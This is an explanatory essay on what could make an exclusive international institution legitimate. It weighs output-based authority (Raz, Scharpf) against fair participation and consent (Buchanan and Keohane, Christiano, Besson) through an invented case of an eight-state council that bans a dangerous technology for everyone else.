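# Results or fair participation: what could make an exclusive international institution legitimate

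## What does it mean for an international body to be legitimate, and for it to be exclusive?

Legitimacy, in political philosophy, is the right to rule. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for states, where it distinguishes a government that collects taxes from a gang that collects protection money. Since the Second World War, states have passed considerable power to international institutions, which raises the question of whether these institutions also have a right to rule. The World Trade Organization (WTO) can press a state to change its health or environmental policy, and the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions on individuals. Some international bodies let a few states decide for all the rest. Their defenders justify this by the results, while critics answer that those who live under a body's decisions should have a fair part in making them.

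In an imaginary case, eight states set up a council to control one dangerous technology. The council licenses the technology to users in those states and forbids it to the other 185 members of the United Nations, none of which can join or vote. It claims that this cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 0.5% a year to 0.3%. These figures are invented and not based on any real technology. If they held steady, and each year's risk were independent of the last, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years would fall from about 22% to about 14%.

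### Normative, sociological and legal legitimacy

People who disagree about whether the council is legitimate may mean different things by the word. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes the two most common senses. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, whether or not anyone believes it does. It has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it has that right. A good survey could settle whether the council has sociological legitimacy, but not whether it has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane think public disputes about the WTO are typically normative, because the parties already know that opinion is divided and are disagreeing about whether the organisation has the right to rule.

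The sociological sense of legitimacy owes most to the German sociologist Max Weber, who used it to explain why some political orders last. Weber traced obedience to faith in tradition, in a leader's charisma or in the legality of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts his view that such faith produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. His concept does not address whether the ruler deserves that faith.

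The third sense of legitimacy is the one lawyers use. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, defines legal legitimacy as the property that gives rise to a legal obligation to submit to or support an act, a rule or an institution. Lawyers often equate it with legal validity, which roughly means that a rule was made by the correct legal process. An act can therefore be morally legitimate but illegal. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over Kosovo, an international commission called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". An institution can also be lawful without being morally legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states created it lawfully by consent, since many of the consenting governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. The treaty among the eight could therefore be legally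 valid without settling whether the institution is morally legitimate.

The senses are distinct, but the facts they describe affect one another. An institution's ability to do its job may depend on whether states regard its rules as binding. If most of the 185 ignored the council's ban, the fall to 0.3% would probably not happen, and the council would lose its main defence.

### The right to rule

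Buchanan and Keohane define ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. On their account, the right to rule requires that the institution's officials be morally justified in making and enforcing the rules, and that the people or states under the rules have content-independent reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere when others do.

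A reason to follow a rule is content-independent when it holds whatever one thinks of that particular rule. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even a rule she finds useless. Valentini (2018), in *The content-independence of political obligation*, applies the idea to law as doing what the law commands because the law commands it, and not because of the merits of the action. Suppose the council bans a minor medical use of the technology, and scientists in one of the 185 states judge that use harmless. If the council has authority, the state has some reason to comply even with this ban. A state that complies only with the bans it finds convincing is treating the council as an adviser. Most philosophers allow that a grave enough opposing consideration can outweigh the reason to comply.

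Whether a body serves a state's interests is a separate question from whether it has the right to rule. A small state without its own experts might do better by following all of the council's rules than by examining each one. Its reason for obeying would then be self-interest, which would lapse when its circumstances changed.

Theorists disagree about how much the right to rule includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things that political authorities typically claim: a justification for issuing directives and enforcing them by coercion, a power to impose duties on their subjects, and a right to rule that corresponds to those duties. Many philosophers who write about states assume a strong version, in which subjects have a duty to obey all the rules and the state may use force and exclude rival authorities. Buchanan and Keohane think this is too strong for global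 institutions, which generally have no coercive power, so they require only moral reasons to comply, not a duty to obey.

Their weaker standard suits the WTO better than it suits the council of eight. The council bars most of the world from a whole technology, reserves it for its own members, and would need to enforce the ban. That is close to the power a state claims over its citizens, so the weaker standard may be too lenient. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues that a policy that cuts into life, liberty, property or deeply held values needs stronger justification than one that leaves everybody better off. By that measure, the strength of the justification the council needs depends heavily on what the 185 give up. A ban on a weapon nobody else wanted would be easier to defend than a ban on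 a technology that also generates cheap power or cures disease.

### Why legitimacy is a lower bar than justice

An institution can be unjust in some respects and still have the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for separating legitimacy from justice. First, people disagree so widely about what justice requires that hardly any institution could get enough support to work if people supported only those they considered just. Second, even if everyone agreed about justice, progress towards it would require effective institutions, so withholding support from every imperfect one would undermine that progress.

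The distinction changes what a critic should aim for. If the council were legitimate but divided the costs of its ban unfairly, critics should press for reform without obstructing the council in the meantime. If it were illegitimate, its claim to authority would be unfounded and the 185 would owe it no support, though they might still have their own good reasons to leave the technology alone.

Philosophers differ on whether justice guarantees legitimacy. John Rawls held that a just institution is always legitimate, though a legitimate one may be unjust. For Philip Pettit, whose theory of freedom centres on domination (being subject to a power one does not control), a state can have either quality without the other. It is just if the order it imposes promotes freedom for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A perfectly fair ban by the council might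 therefore be legitimate on Rawls's view, but on Pettit's its legitimacy would depend on how the eight came to impose it.

### Input, output and throughput

The usual vocabulary for what makes an institution legitimate comes from work on the European Union, whose institutions make binding rules without resembling a national democracy. Scharpf began using the terms "input" and "output" in 1970. They belong to systems theory, in which David Easton (1965) described a political system as taking in citizens' demands and support and producing decisions. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) uses the two terms to interpret Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people."

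Input legitimacy corresponds to government by the people. Decisions should come from the real preferences of those who must obey them, who can then accept the laws as their own. If everyone has consented, nobody has grounds for complaint. But, as Scharpf notes, seeking consensus among people with conflicting interests may block any effective solution.

Output legitimacy corresponds to government for the people. On this view, people have reason to obey public power because it can deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Scharpf's version covers both good results and institutions that stop rulers from abusing their power, such as bills of rights and independent courts. Later writers tend to use the term for performance alone.

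Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, argued that this pair left out what happens between the demand and the decision. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, called the missing part throughput legitimacy and added government *with* the people, through consultation, to Lincoln's list. Michael Zürn and others, mainly in Germany and neighbouring countries, had already used the idea to describe the quality of decision-making. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether policy-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open. Input and throughput legitimacy both concern how decisions come about, and together they make up procedural legitimacy, although Schmidt and Wood use "procedural" only for throughput.

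For the council of eight, a vote for the 185 would count as input. A duty to publish its reasons and hear outside objections would count as throughput, and a lower risk of catastrophe would count as output. Schmidt admits that these categories can overlap, since a group that lobbies for its own cause may also be present when officials draft the rule.

Schmidt and Wood report that scholars often assume input and output legitimacy can compensate for each other, so that good policy offsets limited participation and popular approval excuses poor results. They argue that throughput is different, because an open and honest process cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, although a corrupt one can discredit both. Scharpf, writing about democratic states, holds that strength on one dimension never fully makes up for weakness on another.

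His discussion of independent central banks shows why. In a central bank, as in the council, unelected specialists make decisions that greatly affect everyone. But a central bank's independence generally rests on ordinary legislation that sets its purpose and its means, and elected politicians can repeal that legislation if the bank stays in conflict with what majorities want. The 185 have no comparable power over the council.

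These terms are also harder to apply to an international body. Scharpf's output is a benefit to "the governed", and it is usually clear who they are within a state, but not for the council. If they are the citizens of its eight members, the council might score well by protecting them at everyone else's expense. Output legitimacy therefore has to count what the institution achieves for everyone it affects.

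### How a body can shut states out

A body may be open to any state that accepts its conditions of membership. Buchanan and Keohane describe the WTO in roughly this way, saying that a state must belong to take an effective part in the world economy, and must accept a large number of intrusive rules to belong. A state that stays out has in a sense chosen to, though it may have had little real choice. The natural complaint is therefore about the conditions of membership.

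Other bodies restrict membership by setting criteria or by naming their members. Outsiders can work towards meeting some criteria, such as a rule that members must run safe laboratories. Other criteria exclude some states permanently. Only European states may join the European Union, so Brazil and Japan cannot qualify whatever they do, and a rule that members must have possessed the technology before a certain date would exclude every state that had not. The council of eight has no criteria and lists its members by name.

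An institution with open membership can still be exclusive in how it makes decisions. Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but only five have permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council, which can make decisions that bind all members. The others can at best win a temporary seat without a veto. States consented to this when they joined, but lawyers generally read the UN Charter as giving members no right to leave unilaterally, so their consent is irrevocable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* notes.

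An international body is exclusive, in the strict sense, if most states cannot join it or if joining gives them no share in its main decisions. The WTO is not exclusive in this sense, however demanding its conditions for joining are. A state is excluded if an exclusive body affects it and it has no share in that body's decisions.

### Affecting a state and claiming to bind it

Almost any important decision has effects abroad. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, the Bundesbank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France. French voters had no say in those rates and would not have approved them. France had a grievance about these side effects and might reasonably have asked for its interests to be considered or for a joint policy, but the Bundesbank never told France what to do.

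The council of eight does issue an order. Under international law, however, a treaty does not bind states that are not parties to it, so the eight can bind one another but their treaty alone cannot impose a legal duty on the other 185. For that they would need another route, such as a binding decision of the Security Council or a rule of customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and can bind a state that never expressly agreed to it. Scharpf's own proposal for overcoming deadlock in the European Union was that groups of member states adopt common solutions that apply only within the group, whereas the council's prohibition applies to everyone except the group that adopted it.

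The line between affecting outsiders and binding them is not always sharp. The eight could drop the language of prohibition and announce that they will cut off trade with any state that builds the technology. They would then formally command nobody, but penalizing non-compliance with a public rule is part of what Buchanan and Keohane mean by ruling, and a poor state that depends on that trade would notice little difference. A body binds outsiders if it sets a standard for them and penalizes them for breaking it, even if it does not call the standard a prohibition.

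Theories of how an international body could acquire authority over states tend to fall between two poles, the consent of those states and some form of global democracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority*. The 185 states outside the council of eight did not agree to the ban and have no vote on it, so the case for the council has to start from the lower risk.

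## Can good results alone give a body the right to rule?

Defenders of the council of eight could argue that the 185 excluded states should obey it because everyone is safer when they do. The best-developed theory behind this kind of argument is the service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz says it addresses how anyone could be justified in subjecting their own will to someone else's. He answers that an authority earns its position by helping the people under it do what they already have good reason to do.

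### Authority as a service

The core of Raz's theory is the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, A has legitimate authority over B if B would conform better to the reasons that apply to B by intending to be guided by A's directives than by not. These reasons must exist independently of A's commands. If the council threatened a state with a trade embargo, the state would have a new reason to comply, but the threat would add nothing to the council's authority. The reasons are also objective, as Antoinette Scherz notes in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, so a government can be mistaken about them.

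Suppose a state has to decide whether each of 100 uses of the technology is safe. It would judge 80 correctly by itself, and the council would judge 95 correctly. The state gets 95 right if it always follows the council, but 80 if it follows the council only when it agrees, because it then acts as it would have alone. This is why Raz thinks an authority's directives provide exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to set aside some of the considerations one would otherwise act on. The state will sometimes have to follow a ruling it thinks is wrong, and in five cases the ruling will be wrong.

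Raz adds an independence condition, which limits the thesis to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. A government that chose its citizens' spouses might make better matches than they would, but most people think they should choose for themselves. Whole peoples have a similar claim to govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the right of self-determination reflects people's preference for their own bad rulers over foreigners who may be more competent.

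The council claims authority over the whole technology by forbidding it, but under Raz's independence condition it might have authority only over the dangerous experiments. It seems that each state should decide for itself whether to accept some unemployment in return for cheap power, but not whether to run an experiment that could kill people on other continents.

Raz also holds that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since they cannot reliably follow the right authority if they have to guess which one it is. If the council kept its evidence secret, it might lack authority over states that could not check its accuracy, even if it was usually right. Publishing the evidence might not be enough either, because it is hard to prove that a catastrophe would have happened without the council.

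### Authority over some states and not others

The philosopher John Tasioulas applied Raz's thesis to international law. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, authority can vary by subject, so the law on the use of force might be legitimate while trade law is not. It can also vary by state, because only some states would do better by following a given body of law. Scherz makes a similar point about domestic law: on Raz's view, the state's drug safety rules might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist.

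If superior judgement were the council's only claim to authority, it would have least authority over the states that the ban is mainly meant to stop. Those states have scientists as good as the council's, so they might gain nothing from following its guidance. States without laboratories or experts would gain most from it, but they are unlikely to build the technology.

Powerful states could use similar reasoning to excuse themselves from general rules. Tasioulas rejects the argument that the United States is not bound by the ordinary law on the use of force because it can use its military strength to promote justice in ways that others cannot. As Scherz reports, he holds that states have reasons to respect and promote the self-determination of people in other states, and that it is hard to see how they could do so without a network of universally binding legal norms. He still accepts that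 authority can in general vary from state to state.

Whether a state has good reason to comply with the ban therefore depends largely on whether its reasons include duties to foreigners. Imagine a state of 10 million people in which the technology would save 2,000 lives a year. Its use there would add 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity. That added risk amounts to 500 expected deaths a year among the state's own people, so if only they count, the state does better by ignoring the ban. Across a world of 8 billion people, it amounts to 400,000 expected deaths a year, so the state does much better by complying if foreigners count at anything close to their full weight.

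If duties to foreigners count, the eight members have them too. Tasioulas's argument against American exceptionalism applies to any state that wants others to follow a rule from which it is exempt. The eight could not justify a permanent list of members by claiming that they handle the technology more safely than anyone else, though that claim might justify a licence for whoever meets a safety standard.

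Scherz goes further than Tasioulas and argues that an international institution has authority either over all the states within its jurisdiction or over none of them. In her view, authority that binds only some states is unreliable for everyone, and the most basic reason for political authority, respect for others as equals, applies to every state. She allows that an institution might have authority over human rights but not over trade. On her account, the council could not defend its ban by showing that it served most of the 185 well.

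Besson (2009), in *The Authority of International Law*, also starts from Raz but gives coordination a larger role. Some questions are of common concern, meaning that one shared answer is better than each party doing its best alone. People who disagree about the right answer may then have reason to follow a body that helps them coordinate, even if it knows no more than they do. This avoids the problem of the expert state, since good scientists do not help a state much if its neighbours all follow different rules. Consent can make coordination easier, but Besson does not think authority comes from it. In a later article, Besson argues that consent still has a central role in international law-making because democratic states reasonably disagree.

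On this view, the council could be legitimate without the consent of the 185. But its ban is an odd kind of coordination. When everyone drives on the left, every driver follows the rule and benefits from it. The council's rule is closer to one that reserves the road for eight drivers. It might still prevent crashes and make the other drivers safer, but they could have coordinated in other ways that left them some use of the road.

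Besson also treats individuals, rather than states, as the ultimate subjects of international law. The ban might hurt a dictator who wanted the technology as a weapon but benefit his people. A government might also accept the ban in return for a payment that never reached the patients who needed the forbidden treatment. In either case, asking the government would not be a way to judge how well the council served the country.

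### Whose benefit, and compared with what?

A body can be effective without benefiting the people it rules. In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015) argues that output legitimacy has a democratic side, because it depends on how far a system of government produces results that serve the public interest. He therefore rejects the common view that it is another name for effectiveness or efficiency. For an international organisation, the relevant interest is the global public interest. The organisation's ability to protect it depends on whether it can keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and make well-informed decisions.

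Steffek thinks this may require some protection from politics. If every interested party could press its claims on an organisation's officials, the strongest would often win. A defender of the council could use this argument to explain why the 185 have no vote, since some of them might trade safety for commercial advantage.

But the eight are themselves a powerful faction. They own the technology, and their companies gain if nobody else may use it. Steffek's argument would support protecting the council's inspectors from all governments, including the eight that appoint them and pay their salaries. Keeping out the 185 would protect the council from its weaker critics but leave it open to pressure from the eight governments that run it.

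Expertise does not fully solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that good decisions also depend on how officials weigh evidence and on their character. It cites research on the International Court of Justice which found that the side a judge takes in a dispute aligns very closely with how the judge's home state votes in the United Nations General Assembly. The judges may simply share their countries' outlook rather than take instructions from their governments, but the correlation still gives the 185 some reason to doubt that experts chosen by the eight would be neutral about a ban that benefits the eight.

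Steffek also warns of technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on interests they assume citizens have without checking those assumptions against what citizens say. The council might assume that every country would give up cheap power for a lower risk of catastrophe. Many might, but a country where power cuts regularly close hospitals could reasonably disagree. Steffek would allow broad debate about the public interest when needed, while keeping powerful factions at a distance. An output theory that includes this remedy makes legitimacy depend on more than results.

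The size of the benefit also depends on the alternative. The council compares its risk of 0.3% a year with 0.5% in a world without it, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. If a treaty open to every state could bring the risk down to 0.32%, the council's comparative benefit, the good it does beyond the best feasible alternative, would be 0.02 percentage points.

Raz's thesis does not capture this because it compares what happens when a state follows an authority with what happens when that state does not. If the council already exists and the open treaty does not, each of the 185 might do better by following the council, even if the council's existence prevents the treaty. The thesis can therefore guide a state's response to the council without showing that the council should exist.

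### Do small groups achieve more?

The eight might answer that an open treaty is not feasible because 193 states would never agree on one. Climate policy researchers have written extensively about this argument. *A minilateral solution for global climate change* (Falkner, 2015) examines proposals for minilateralism, in which a few key states negotiate instead of nearly all of them. The proposed groups range from just the United States and China to about twenty countries. One well-known proposal would include about twenty countries responsible for 75% to 80% of the world's emissions.

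One argument for exclusive bodies is that small groups bargain more easily. They have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike, and negotiators who meet in private are less tempted to perform for an audience at home. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord.

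Falkner thinks the Accord succeeded because it avoided the hardest questions, especially how to divide the cost of cutting emissions. Meeting in a smaller group does not change what countries want, so if the major emitters do not want to pay for cuts, a club that includes them will face the same deadlock as the full conference. A club without them can agree more easily, but its members produce a smaller share of emissions.

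Small groups can also create benefits that only members receive. The usual model is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. It began with 23 countries, completed five rounds of trade talks in its first twenty years, and gave its members lower tariffs and a way to settle disputes. These benefits attracted other countries, and by April 2015 the WTO had 161 members. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join, and many observers credit them with its nearly universal membership.

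Falkner doubts that this would work as well for the climate. A stable climate benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it, so a club has to offer members something else, such as finance or technology. It could also penalise outsiders with tariffs. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that a 2% tariff on all imports from non-members might be enough to make joining worthwhile. Falkner replies that large economies would probably fight such a tariff instead of joining, just as the United States, China and India fought the European Union's attempt to include foreign airlines in its emissions trading scheme. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions did not face such a challenge, partly because all the major economies had accepted the agreement.

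The council of eight would probably find agreement easier than the climate negotiators did. Its members would share a valuable technology, much as GATT's members shared the gains from trade, and most of the burden of the ban would fall on states outside the council. That makes easy agreement weaker evidence of good results, since the members may agree quickly because they have found the best policy or because the people who would object are absent.

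The GATT example also depends on outsiders being able to join by accepting the rules, because benefits reserved for members change outsiders' behaviour only under that condition. The council's list of members is fixed, so it can penalise outsiders but cannot offer them membership, which leaves deterrence as its main way of securing compliance.

Some proposals try to keep the advantages of a small group while letting others take part. The political scientist Robyn Eckersley suggested a Climate Council of between eight and 23 members, chosen from the most capable countries, the most responsible and the most vulnerable. It would negotiate first and then submit its agreements to the full membership of the United Nations climate convention. Falkner thinks this would bring back many of the disagreements that had blocked the larger talks, and concludes that the conflict between input and output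 legitimacy cannot be fully resolved. He was writing before the Paris Agreement of December 2015, but he already noted a shift towards voluntary national pledges, which do not need a small group to impose them. The case for small groups is therefore strongest when the members' interests already align and they mainly bind themselves, and the council of eight meets only the first of these conditions.

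### Being justified and being owed obedience

Even if the council reduces the risk, benefits everyone, and does better than any open treaty could, it still might not have a right to be obeyed. A passer-by may be justified in taking a drunk driver's car keys, but that does not give the passer-by authority to tell the driver how to get home. Likewise, the council might be justified in sabotaging a laboratory that was about to cause a disaster, even though the state that owned the laboratory never had a duty to obey the council.

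A. John Simmons applies this distinction to states. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, but that does not oblige anyone to buy a policy. In the passage that Scherz quotes, Simmons says that just states, like good insurance companies, have no moral claim on the allegiance of people who have not signed up to them. Leslie Green makes a similar point about Raz's thesis with the example of an investment adviser, Carol, whose client David would always do best by following her advice. David would have good reason to put her in charge of his money, but she is not in charge until he does. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, says the general fault is relying on the wrong kind of reason, because the fact that I would act better by obeying you does not show that you are entitled to my obedience.

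Simmons leaves one exception, for cases where refusing to support an institution would affect how people perform their duties to others, and Scherz builds her reply on it. Buying insurance and investing money mainly concern the person who does it, but when people live alongside each other, everyone's actions can interfere with everyone else's freedom, and only common laws can settle fairly what each may do. States are in the same position when they deal with war or climate change. A state that builds a technology capable of killing people abroad cannot claim that its decision concerns only itself.

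This is a strong reply to the insurance example, and it means the 185 could not refuse all restrictions merely because they had never agreed to any. But it does not show that they must obey this particular council. A duty to reduce the risk of catastrophe is owed to the people who might die, and a state could fulfil it by banning the technology on its own or by joining another safety treaty. Scherz accepts that even a moral obligation to do what a directive requires does not make its issuer a legitimate authority.

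David Enoch's example of a volunteer in an emergency, which Scherz discusses, suggests how someone who gives useful instructions might come to have authority. A passenger shouts "All to the left!" and the others have good reason to move, because they need to act together and everyone can hear her. Enoch thinks she does not yet have authority, though she might gain it if people made a practice of coordinating through her. Scherz doubts that time alone is enough. She thinks such a practice creates authority only because something like consent develops along with it, and that authority ultimately needs a procedure through which its subjects can authorise it as equals.

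Consent still need not be strictly necessary. Scherz follows the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that when an institution pursues a morally required aim, states that stay out must show how they contribute to that aim in other ways. They should either join the institution or set up another that credibly pursues the same aim. Ronald Dworkin reached a related conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of salience. If enough states, with enough people, have agreed on a code of practice, other states have at least a provisional duty to subscribe to it, provided that wider adoption would make both those states and the international order more legitimate.

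These are among the best arguments for binding states without their consent, but the council can make little use of them. Under each, outsiders have a duty to take part in a shared arrangement, and the council excludes the 185. It could still ask them to show how they are reducing the risk, but they could reasonably offer to do so through an institution that would admit them.

A defender of Raz might respond to the objection by widening the thesis. If the reasons that apply to states include reasons to treat one another as equals, an authority that ignores fair procedure does not help states conform to their reasons, however well it prevents disasters. Christiano and Daniel Viehoff read the thesis roughly this way. Hershovitz (2003) argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* that the thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Scherz reports that Hershovitz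 also doubts the thesis can include the value of fair procedures, because a thesis that could absorb every rival theory would have no content of its own.

On a narrow reading of the thesis, good results can establish the council's authority, but Carol's good investment advice could then establish her authority over David. On a wide reading, Carol's advice is not enough because David has a claim to decide for himself. But then the 185 can make a similar claim about council decisions that will shape their economies and expose their people to risk.

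## Why should fair participation matter if the results are good?

The 185 states outside the council of eight could give three reasons for wanting a share in its decisions. Including them would recognise their people as the moral equals of the members' people. They would bring knowledge of their own countries that the members lack. Their participation would also make it harder for the members to write rules that favour the members' own companies.

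### What remains when the results are certain

Suppose everybody knew that the council would always choose the best policy for the world. More knowledge could not improve its decisions, and there would be no self-serving decisions to prevent, so only the claim to equal standing would keep its full force. David Lefkowitz (2016) makes a similar division in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*. He starts from three interests that Thomas Christiano says people have in shaping common rules: correcting other people's biases, being at home in the world, and being treated as equals. Lefkowitz thinks correcting biases matters mainly because it leads to fairer treatment, so this interest would lose most of its force if fair treatment were already certain.

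Part of the argument from knowledge might also hold, since officials who never ask what people value risk the paternalism that Steffek warned about. But officials could learn what people value from a good survey, so this is a reason to consult the 185, not necessarily to give them a vote.

Strong evidence that the council saves lives weakens its excuse for not asking the 185 excluded states to agree to it, because they share in the benefit. Suppose the catastrophe would kill half of humanity and the council cuts the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.3%. That saves eight million expected lives a year. Few people would give that up for a fairer procedure, so equal standing could seem a weak reason for participation. But if the benefit were known to be that large, most of the 185 would have good reason to agree when asked. The eight members have most to fear from a vote when the evidence is disputed,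 and then the other two reasons for participation also apply.

In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) argues that equal standing also explains why people should obey decisions they think are mistaken. He asks what is wrong with obeying an institution that tends to do good things only when it orders good things. When people have made a decision as equals, those who disagree but obey it are treating the others as equals. He considers authority that rests on results more "tenuous" because people dispute what the results will be, but he accepts that it exists and thinks the authority of courts and government departments partly depends on it.

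Joseph Raz answered Christiano's question by arguing that people who pick and choose among an authority's directives will often choose wrongly. Christiano replies with the case of George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them. George is less skilled than the committed Nazi who would otherwise get the job, so production is slower under him, and he can keep the post only by treating his orders as binding. He acts on his own reasons better by following orders than by disobeying them, but the Nazis have no legitimate authority over him.

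Lefkowitz thinks authority can still rest on results despite such cases. If people in George's position obey, it is not because they think a deeply unjust state is a better judge of justice than they are. When an institution is a better judge, people who reject its rules rely on their own biased judgement and may treat others less justly as a result. National politicians know little about people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own voters, so an international institution may not have to be very good to do better. Lefkowitz concludes that international law can have some legitimacy even if its procedure was unfair. But the council is run by politicians from eight countries who have the same incentives, so it would need to give the 185 some reason to think its judgement was less biased than theirs.

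### The consent of every state

The traditional procedural standard requires states to consent to an international institution. Buchanan and Keohane object that many governments have no right to speak for their people. A defender of the standard might accept this objection and claim only that requiring every state to agree is a useful way to stop strong states from exploiting weak ones.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that requiring every state's consent would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". A single dictator could deprive a valuable institution of legitimacy by refusing to sign. Unanimity is hard to reach even without dictators. If each of 193 states independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a treaty, the chance of all of them agreeing would be about 14%. Besson and Marti describe a "double bind" of equal state consent, which can paralyse international organisations that need to be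 both effective and legitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that weak states do not need the veto as protection, because they are the majority in multilateral institutions and powerful states generally threaten them less when acting inside those institutions than outside them. This is plausible for an organisation such as the WTO, but a weak state with no seat in the council of eight cannot be part of a majority there.

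The council fails the standard of unanimous consent, because only eight of 193 states have agreed to it. That alone does not make it illegitimate, since a much fairer treaty would also fail if one dictator held out. But this objection to a veto shows only that an institution can be legitimate without the consent of some states, not that the council can be legitimate when no state outside it has consented.

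### The consent of democratic states

Democratic governments have a better claim to speak for their people, so their consent carries more moral weight. Besson, who defends democratic state consent, adds that it must respect basic political equality and be free, fair and informed.

Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such consent is often free. Joining the WTO, for instance, is hardly voluntary for a weak democracy. They also point out that officials inside an institution make many decisions that no voter considers, and that each further step between voters and officials weakens the voters' control. Their third objection is that the consent of democracies does not protect people who live under dictatorships. Since democracies tend to be richer, an institution that answers only to them might serve their voters while harming the world's poorest people.

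They still keep democratic consent in their own standard, because imposing rules on a democracy without its agreement seems to violate its people's right to govern themselves. In their view, there is a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Not every such state has to agree. Some may prefer isolation (Switzerland did not join the United Nations until 2002), and opposition from a democracy fighting an unjust war could not discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars.

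Suppose that 80 of the 185 are democracies that respect rights, and that all eight council members are too. The council would then have the consent of only eight of the 88 democracies, and the presumption would count heavily against it. The council might discount the objections of a democracy that was recklessly building the technology, but it could not discount the objections of all 80. The fact that its own members were democratic would not help much, since their voters would have no particular reason to care how the ban burdened other countries.

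### Global democracy

Buchanan and Keohane think it is not feasible to give everyone in the world an equal say, which is the natural alternative if the consent of governments leaves so many people out. No political structure exists through which the world's people could control global institutions, and a federation of existing states would include many governments that are not legitimate themselves. There is also no global public, meaning a worldwide community that regularly discusses common problems and accepts that it should decide them together. A worldwide election would not be enough, because a democracy worth having also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials.

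The political theorists David Held and Pietro Maffettone accept much of this criticism, but in *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values* they distinguish democratic values from the institutions that usually express them. A global body can be transparent and accountable, and can hear the people its decisions affect, even if majority voting does not suit it. Buchanan and Keohane's own standard already requires accountability, so the disagreement is partly about what to call democratic.

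Held and Maffettone also say that part of the case against global democracy is that democratic standards don't fit most global bodies, which have much less power than the states those standards were developed for. This objection is weaker for the council, whose ban comes close to state power, than for an agency that publishes technical standards. But a vote on the council's decisions would still be hard to organise, because there is no global public.

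Voting by states would be easier to arrange than voting by people, but Christiano (2015) raises two objections to it in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*. First, states have very different populations, so giving each one vote does not treat individuals as equals. If the council put its decisions to all 193 states, its members would have about 4% of the votes, even if half the world's people lived in those countries. Second, outside majorities could impose laws that do not work with a country's own legal and political system. Counting people instead of states would not solve this second problem. If China and Vietnam settled their treaties by a joint popular vote, the Chinese majority could decide every treaty.

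### Fair association among democratic states

Christiano's own proposal, a "fair democratic association", keeps state consent but changes it to serve democratic ends. He starts with states because they are still the best means of holding large-scale power accountable to ordinary people. They also maintain legal and welfare systems that took centuries to develop, and damaging these would leave many people worse off. He hopes for more centralised democratic institutions in the long run, but thinks trying to build a world state now would be self-defeating.

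He makes four changes to the traditional doctrine of consent:

- The states that consent must be highly representative of their people.
- Experts may have some independence in making rules, if they effectively pursue the aims that states have set.
- States must negotiate fairly, as equals.
- States lose the right to refuse for certain bad reasons when the aim is morally mandatory.

Mandatory aims are goals that states have a duty to pursue and can achieve only together. Christiano's list includes maintaining international security, protecting people from the worst human rights abuses, relieving severe poverty, establishing a decent trading system and avoiding global environmental disaster. Preventing a catastrophe that could kill half of humanity would presumably belong on the list.

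A state may still refuse to join a particular scheme if it proposes a workable alternative. People reasonably disagree about how to end poverty or slow climate change, and Christiano thinks the world benefits when different groups of states try different methods. But the state must explain its refusal in good faith. It may not rely on beliefs that, say, 97% of well-informed scientists reject, or leave the burden to others. It also may not insist on a rival scheme if splitting the effort would defeat the common aim. If it refuses on grounds like these, other states may pressure it and in some cases coerce it. This answers the objection about tyrants, because a dictator who refused to join for selfish reasons would lose the right to refuse.

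Fair negotiation is harder to achieve because those who most need an agreement often have the least bargaining power. The party with the least at stake can walk away most easily, so it can demand better terms. Christiano compares the extreme case to charging a drowning person a fortune for an easy rescue. The rescuer uses no force or fraud, but the drowning person's promise to pay creates little obligation.

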